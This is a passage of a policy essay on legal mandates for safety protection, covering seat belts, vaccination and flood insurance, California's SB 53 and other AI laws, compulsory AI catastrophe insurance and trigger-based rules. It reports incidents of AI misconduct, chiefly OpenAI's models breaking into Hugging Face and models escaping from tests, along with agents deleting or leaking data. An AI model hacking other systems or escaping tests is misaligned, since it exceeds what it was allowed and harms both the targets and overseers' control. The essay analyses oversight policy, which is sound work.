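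Those who stay may take more risks because they know they can undo a deletion. If the protection prevents 80% of losses, they would need to have more than five times as many accidents to end up worse off than with no protection. If it prevents only 20%, an increase of more than 25% would be enough. False reassurance is therefore most dangerous when the protection is weak. An undo period also doesn't help when an agent leaks data, or corrupts it so slowly that nobody notices for a week. A host that advertises "agent protection" without stating these limits encourages customers to rely on it too much.

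An insurer could make the undo period a condition of covering losses caused by AI agents. The undo period would be easier to verify than most cyber security measures, because the host can confirm that the setting is on and report if someone turns it off. The insurer would not have to rely on a questionnaire the way Travelers did.

Whether the host offers the default depends on what it gains. If each of the 500 departing customers had brought in $2,000 of profit a year, the host loses $1 million while its customers save $120 million. The default would pay for itself if the host had to bear even 1% of its customers' losses. But if its contract limits what it owes each customer to a year's fees of, say, $5,000, preventing 60 losses saves it at most $300,000. Railway added the delay anyway, after an incident that embarrassed it publicly. A host that has had no such incident, and whose customers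 have not thought to ask for the default, could reasonably conclude that offering it would lose money.

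## Mandates: when the law requires protection

The host in the last example would lose customers by adding an undo period. If the law required every host to offer one, those customers couldn't switch to a host without it. A mandate works whether a company underestimates a risk or estimates it correctly but expects others to bear the harm.

Some companies both underestimate the risk and expect to bear only part of the loss, and then milder remedies may not be enough. In the worked example, managers who put the yearly chance of disaster at 0.5% instead of 1%, and expect to bear only 30% of the loss, value the $40,000 safeguard at about $10,400. They would still refuse it if someone only corrected their estimate or only made the business liable for the whole loss.

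Under a mandate they have to buy the protection, but they still believe they would save $29,600 by breaking the law. If inspectors catch one offender in ten, the fine must exceed $296,000 to make complying look cheaper. A mandate therefore depends on enforcement much more than a default does.

A mandate can also waste money if waiting for evidence would have been sensible. Suppose a regulator knows only that the yearly chance of harm is either 0.2% or 1.8%, and requires 10,000 businesses to buy the safeguard. The businesses and their customers gain about $847 million if the chance is 1.8%, but lose about $261 million if it is 0.2%. A regulator that could find out which is correct within a year would do about as well by waiting.

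### Seat belts

American car makers have had to fit seat belts since 1968, but in 1984 only about 14% of drivers wore them. A belt takes seconds to fasten and mostly protects the person wearing it, so indifference to harm to other people can't explain much of the low use. A better explanation is that drivers misjudged the risk, since the danger on any one trip is tiny.

Regulators first tried to enforce seat belt use through the car itself. Most new cars of the 1974 model year had an ignition interlock, which stopped the engine from starting until the people in front had buckled up. The researcher Leon Robertson observed belt use of about 59% in these cars, compared with 28% in 1973 models that had only a buzzer and a warning light. But drivers hated the interlock, partly because a bag of groceries on the passenger seat could keep the car from starting. In October 1974, after the rule had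 been in force for about a year, Congress banned the government from requiring the interlock.

The first state law requiring adults to wear seat belts took effect in New York in December 1984. Every other state except New Hampshire followed, and national use is now about 91%. Roughly three-quarters of people in New Hampshire wear them without such a law, so habit and better information must account for part of the rise in use.

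In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), Alma Cohen and Liran Einav used the different dates of the state laws to separate their effect from the general trend. Belt use rose by about 11 percentage points where police could fine unbelted drivers only after stopping them for something else, and by about 22 points where police could stop drivers for not wearing a belt. Cohen and Einav estimated that if every state adopted the stricter enforcement, belt use would rise from 68% to 77%, saving 500 to 1,200 lives a year, fewer than the government's own figures implied.

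In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that compulsory safety equipment saved no lives overall, because drivers who felt safer drove more dangerously and killed more pedestrians. Cohen and Einav tested this by looking at deaths among people outside the car, whom a seat belt can't protect, and found no significant increase. Their study covers only seat belt use, not all the equipment Peltzman examined. With AI agents, riskier behavior could offset more of the safety gain, because a business decides how much access to give an agent and profits directly from giving it more.

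### School vaccination in California

Unlike a seat belt, a vaccine also protects other families. Until 2016, California let parents refuse school-required vaccines because of their personal beliefs. A measles outbreak that began at Disneyland in December 2014 infected more than 130 people in the state. In June 2015, Governor Jerry Brown signed SB 277, which ended these exemptions starting in the 2016–17 school year and left only medical ones.

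The share of California kindergartners with all the required vaccines rose from 90.4% in 2014–15 to 95.6% in 2016–17. The law did not cause all of that increase. Schools had also become stricter about admitting children who were behind on their vaccines but promised to catch up, and the share of these children fell from about 7% to 2%. In 2019, Nyathi and colleagues compared California with a weighted combination of other states and estimated that measles vaccination rose by 3.3 percentage points and nonmedical exemptions fell by 2.4 points, while medical exemptions rose by 0.4 points.

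By those estimates, new medical exemptions offset about a sixth of the fall in personal belief exemptions. Medical exemptions kept rising, from 0.2% of kindergartners before the law to about 0.9% in 2018–19, and they rose most in counties where personal belief exemptions had been common. Some parents had evidently found cooperative doctors. The mandate still protected many more children than this loophole exempted, but to close it California had to pass a second law in 2019, which lets the state review doctors who write many exemptions.

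### Compulsory flood insurance

Congress made flood insurance compulsory for some homeowners in 1973, the year after Hurricane Agnes, because few people had bought it voluntarily. The requirement applies to homes in official flood zones that have a federally backed mortgage. Lloyd Dixon and colleagues at the research organization RAND estimated in 2006 that 75% to 80% of homeowners subject to the requirement complied. About 20% of homeowners in the same zones who were not subject to it had insurance. The requirement may not account for the whole gap, because people without a mortgage differ in other ways, such as being older.

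Liao and Mulder (2024), in *What's at Stake?*, a working paper from the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, find that mandates increase take-up of flood insurance. They also note that the government has not always enforced the mandate well. Lenders must check that borrowers stay insured, but many sell their mortgages and so have less to lose from a flood.

Their study also suggests that homeowners do not always bear all of their own flood losses. Suppose a family owes $280,000 on a house worth $300,000, and an uninsured flood does $150,000 of damage. The family can stop paying and give up the house. It loses its $20,000 of equity and damages its credit rating, but the lender bears most of the loss. Liao and Mulder used the housing boom and bust of the 2000s in 267 metropolitan areas to test whether this option discourages people from buying flood insurance. When house prices rose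 by 10%, giving owners more equity to lose, the number of policies rose by about 3%. The effect was stronger in states whose laws make default easier on borrowers.

Some homeowners go without flood insurance because lenders and taxpayers would share the cost of the damage, and a clearer map of the flood risk will not persuade them to buy it. A mandate can make them buy it, but only within the zone it covers. Hurricane Sandy flooded New York buildings just outside the official flood zone, where the mandate did not apply.

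### California's law for frontier developers

SB 53 is the best American example of a legislature requiring AI protection before a catastrophe. An earlier, stronger bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them, submit to yearly outside audits and keep the ability to shut them down (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), drew on history, experiments and simulations instead of an AI disaster. State senator Scott Wiener then rewrote SB 53 to follow its recommendations, according to his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

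California legislators passed SB 53 in anticipation of harm, but the law is modest. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators weakened it after lobbying by the technology industry, giving up provisions on safety and liability. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but they write the frameworks themselves. Moses points out that no California law yet sets a safety standard that a model must meet before release. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, compared with the $1 billion that delaying alone cost a developer in the earlier example of a race between two developers.

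SB 53's first big test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. State officials said the incident did not meet the law's threshold for a mandatory report, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law defines a critical incident mostly by deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm, so it left out a near miss, the kind of event that could have warned regulators with the least harm.

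OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company may have changed its mind about the danger. It also had a commercial reason, because a stricter law would bind its competitors too, while a voluntary precaution would slow only OpenAI.

The state then went further in response to harm. In September, Newsom ordered officials to draft stronger rules, and on 18 November his office published the resulting recommendations in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The announcement cited dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped from tests. Under the recommendations, the state would set minimum standards, require independent testing during training and after release, and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an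 emergency. It could also limit the use of AI to design its own successors. Most of these measures would need new legislation.

There is little evidence yet of how well developers comply with SB 53. The law exempts incident reports from public records requests, according to the California Legislature's summary, and the state need not publish its first anonymized account of them until 2027. In February 2026, critics accused OpenAI of releasing a model without following its framework. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, according to the website Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026). If that defense works, developers will have a reason to write vague frameworks.

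California's attorney general went beyond the incident reports and demanded documents from OpenAI in the autumn, as Duball noted in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. In November he sued the company, arguing that its lack of safeguards had led to the break-in, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). If he wins, the prospect of similar lawsuits may influence developers more than a $1 million fine.

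SB 53 makes the most sense as a way to gather evidence. Singer and colleagues defend it on these grounds. So does *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that considers compulsory disclosure the right start for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A disclosure law does little harm if the risk turns out to be small, but it will produce useful evidence only if developers have to report events like the one in July.

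### Other AI laws and the threat of federal override

Other AI laws vary in what prompted them, but none has yet produced much evidence of compliance.

| Law | What prompted it | What it requires | Evidence of compliance by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026 | Mostly harm, after a lawsuit over a 14-year-old's death | A published plan for responding to users who mention suicide; for children, reminders to take a break and limits on sexual content | Slight; companies' first yearly reports to the state are due in July 2027 |
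| New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 | Foresight | Safety frameworks, and incident reports within 72 hours | None, because its duties begin in 2027 |
| The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024 | Mostly foresight | Bans on some uses, tests and incident reports for the most capable models, and controls on "high-risk" uses such as hiring | Most leading developers have signed a voluntary code on how to comply, but Meta refused |

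California legislators passed SB 243 and SB 53 within days of each other. SB 243, which followed a child's death, lets people injured by a violation sue the company for at least $1,000 per violation. SB 53, which followed an expert report, gives the public no such right. Grieving parents may have made it harder for companies to weaken SB 243, although the industry also had less to lose from a law about one kind of product.

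Passing a law early does not guarantee early protection. The EU's rules for high-risk uses were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing many of them until December 2027 because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were not ready. Bryan and Teodoridis worry that rules can lock in the wrong technology, which is a reason to take time over such standards. But postponement also means that people whom an AI system wrongly rejects for a job wait longer for protection. The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only in August 2026, so it has had little time to use it.

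In the United States, the federal government may override state AI laws before anyone can tell whether they work. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order creating a group of government lawyers to challenge these laws in court, and Moses counts California's laws among the targets. In June 2026, a Republican and a Democrat in the House proposed overriding state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The privacy group EPIC argues that neither a president nor a federal agency can cancel a state law, according to the title of Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Congress can override state laws, but it had not done so by early December.

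The threat that Congress will override state laws can delay protection even if Congress never does it. A company that sees a 50% chance that Congress will cancel a rule next year has good reason to put off spending on compliance. An override would do less damage, and might even help, if Congress replaced the state laws with a stronger national law.

### How a weak rule can make AI less safe

A law can also do harm by regulating the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist, such as a medical software company, that adapts the model and sells the result. The developer acts first. Both can spend money to make the product safer, and they share the revenue, which rises with the product's safety and performance.

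In the simplest version, each unit of safety in the final product brings in 1 unit of revenue, which the companies split equally. A company that adds x units of safety pays x². Performance works separately and can be ignored here.

Without a law, each company earns half a unit of revenue for each unit of safety it adds, so it stops at 0.25 units, beyond which more safety would cost more than it earns. The product ends up with 0.5 units of safety. The developer earns half of that, 0.25, and spends 0.25² on safety, for a profit of 0.1875.

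Suppose a law forbids the specialist to sell a product with less than 0.4 units of safety. This law makes the product less safe, even though the product already has 0.5 units. The developer can now add nothing and leave the specialist to reach 0.4 alone. The developer then earns half of 0.4, or 0.2, and spends nothing on safety. That is more than the 0.1875 it earned without the law, so it stops investing in safety, and the product's safety falls to 0.4.

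| Minimum set by law | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Safety of the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 for the specialist | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 for the specialist | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 for the developer | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

With these numbers, a rule for the specialist alone backfires if it sets a minimum between 0.375 and 0.5. Below that range the developer does better by continuing to invest, and above it the law requires more safety than the market was providing. In the last row, each company makes a profit of 0.25, more than it made without a law. Each would have liked to invest more if the other did, but neither could rely on the other's promise.

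Laufer and colleagues proved that some weak rule for specialists backfires in every version of their model with costs of this general form, if both companies would invest in both safety and performance without a law. That condition means buyers already pay for safety, as they might for a medical chatbot that makes fewer mistakes. But buyers pay little to stop a model from helping a stranger build a weapon. If companies would spend nothing on such a protection without a law, a weak rule can't reduce that spending.

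The model therefore gives more reason to worry about laws like SB 243 than about SB 53. A company that runs a companion chatbot may rent the underlying AI from another developer, who could leave the safety work to the company that has to comply. SB 53 regulates the developers themselves, which never backfires in the model. The model also assumes that regulators can measure safety and punish every violation, which no AI regulator can do yet.

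### Compulsory insurance against AI catastrophes

Trout wants the law to make frontier developers buy insurance, so that an insurer with its own money at risk checks their precautions. He warns that a badly designed requirement would achieve little. If many companies had to carry, say, $100 million of cover for all kinds of AI harm, insurers would compete for customers, charge too little and wait to see what went wrong. They would also exclude catastrophes wherever the law allowed.

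Trout would instead require only the few frontier developers to carry insurance, and only for named catastrophic risks, such as attacks on critical infrastructure and help with biological weapons. Each would need about $2 billion or more in cover from an insurer with a high financial rating. He would bar developers from using captive insurers, which are subsidiaries that insure their own parent company, because a developer would then be paying premiums to itself and nobody independent would inspect its work.

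Insurers told Trout that they might charge 6% to 10% of the maximum payout for a few hundred million dollars of cover, and that few would offer much more than $500 million. At 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year. Because ordinary insurers would probably refuse to sell one that large, he proposes that developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If developers didn't, the government could force insurance companies to provide the cover jointly, at a higher price.

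The precedent is the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957, before the first full-scale American nuclear power plant opened. Operators had to buy as much private insurance as they could get, then about $60 million, and the government promised another $500 million. The law capped total liability at the sum of the two. Operators later took over the government's share. Each nuclear site now carries $500 million of insurance, and if an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country would have to contribute up to about $160 million per reactor, bringing the total to roughly $16 billion.

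Congress acted without a disaster here, but largely because the industry asked it to. Manufacturers and electricity companies would not build reactors while an accident could bankrupt them. The cap limited their liability and left the public to bear the cost of any damage above it. AI developers have been willing to build without a cap, so a government has less to offer them in exchange for accepting a mandate.

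Critics of Trout's plan doubt that insurers can price a risk with almost no history. Trout (2026) replies in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that nuclear insurers faced the same problem and did well. They estimated one serious accident per 400 years of reactor operation, which proved roughly right, while a government report estimated one per 20,000 years. He adds that testing an AI model for weaknesses is much cheaper than testing a reactor. But reactors changed slowly, while a developer may replace its best model within months. Tests can also show what a model can do without showing how often someone will use it to cause a disaster.

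Trout's best answer is that even rough premiums would help. An insurer that charged developers more for releasing their models more widely would make reckless expansion more expensive, even if it could not tell which developers were more careful. It could also refuse to cover developers that lacked basic safeguards.

Insurers may also side with their customers by paying for lawyers instead of safety or lobbying to limit what victims can claim. Trout cites a study of American limits on lawsuits in the 1970s and 1980s that found that insurers had surprisingly little influence. A mutual insurer would also be owned by the companies it inspects. Trout argues that no single member would control the board. That is more reassuring with dozens of nuclear operators than with four or five AI developers that all want to release models quickly.

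The nuclear record gives only limited support to Trout's mandate. Serious incidents at American plants have fallen by more than 90%, and Trout gives insurers part of the credit. But insurance had been compulsory for 22 years when Three Mile Island melted down, and much of the improvement came after operators started inspecting one another. The sums are also small compared with the harm a catastrophe could cause. At $10 million per life, $2 billion would compensate for 200 deaths. The case for the mandate therefore depends on the inspections, not on the money it would provide for victims.

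### Laws that wait for a trigger

A legislature that is unsure about a risk can still pass a law that takes effect only if a stated event occurs. Stock exchanges have similar rules. After the crash of October 1987, American exchanges agreed to halt trading whenever prices fell by a set amount in a day. The current rule stops trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls by 7%. Trading stopped under this rule four times in March 2020, and nobody had to debate while prices were falling whether a halt was justified.

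An AI law could work similarly. If a test showed that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, for example, the developer would have to keep it off the market until an independent expert had approved its safeguards. The law would cost developers little until a model had such a result, which suits legislators who want more evidence. It would also save time after a warning, because it would already be in force. Moses notes that Californian bills usually take effect the following January, and that a faster start normally requires a two-thirds vote.

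Choosing the trigger is hard because a dangerous ability is not as easy to measure as a fall of 7%. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold that is easy to check but only loosely related to danger. If developers halved the computation they needed every year, after three years they could build an equally capable model with an eighth as much, and the law might no longer cover it.

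Legal duties triggered by harm can come too late, as happened in July under SB 53's definition of an incident. AEI found that the Hugging Face break-in would not have required a report under the laws of Illinois or New York either. Duties triggered by a model's release would have missed the break-in too, because the models involved included one that OpenAI had not yet released, according to KQED. A better rule would apply to models that developers use internally and count an escape from a test as an incident even if nobody was hurt.

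Developers should not decide for themselves whether they have reached a trigger, because they have reason to delay that decision if it would require them to stop work. OpenAI's framework has a "critical" level of danger that calls for stronger safeguards. After the break-in, the head of a watchdog group told Fortune (2026) that on a plain reading the models had reached that level. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this and said it was still reviewing the incident.

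An outside judge would make mistakes as well. Suppose 5 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and a test identifies 90% of those but also wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. It would flag about 14 of every 100 models, and nine or ten of those would be safe. The first response to a flag should therefore be mild, such as a few weeks' delay for closer examination, with stricter limits only if the examination confirms the danger.

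An official would decide when to use the emergency shutdown power that Newsom's advisers recommended. Officials can respond to dangers that nobody listed in advance, but they can also hesitate, or give in to pressure from a company that employs thousands of people in the state. An automatic rule avoids that hesitation but causes more false alarms. California could combine the two by requiring a short automatic pause after a defined event and then letting an official decide what happens next.

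Legislators can repeal either kind of law before it is used. Congress dropped the seat belt interlock requirement within about a year, and OpenAI and Anthropic loosened their own promises as their models approached the limits they had set. But unlike those promises, a law stops a company's competitors at the same point, so developers could no longer argue that stopping would only let a less careful rival get ahead, unless that rival was outside the law's reach.
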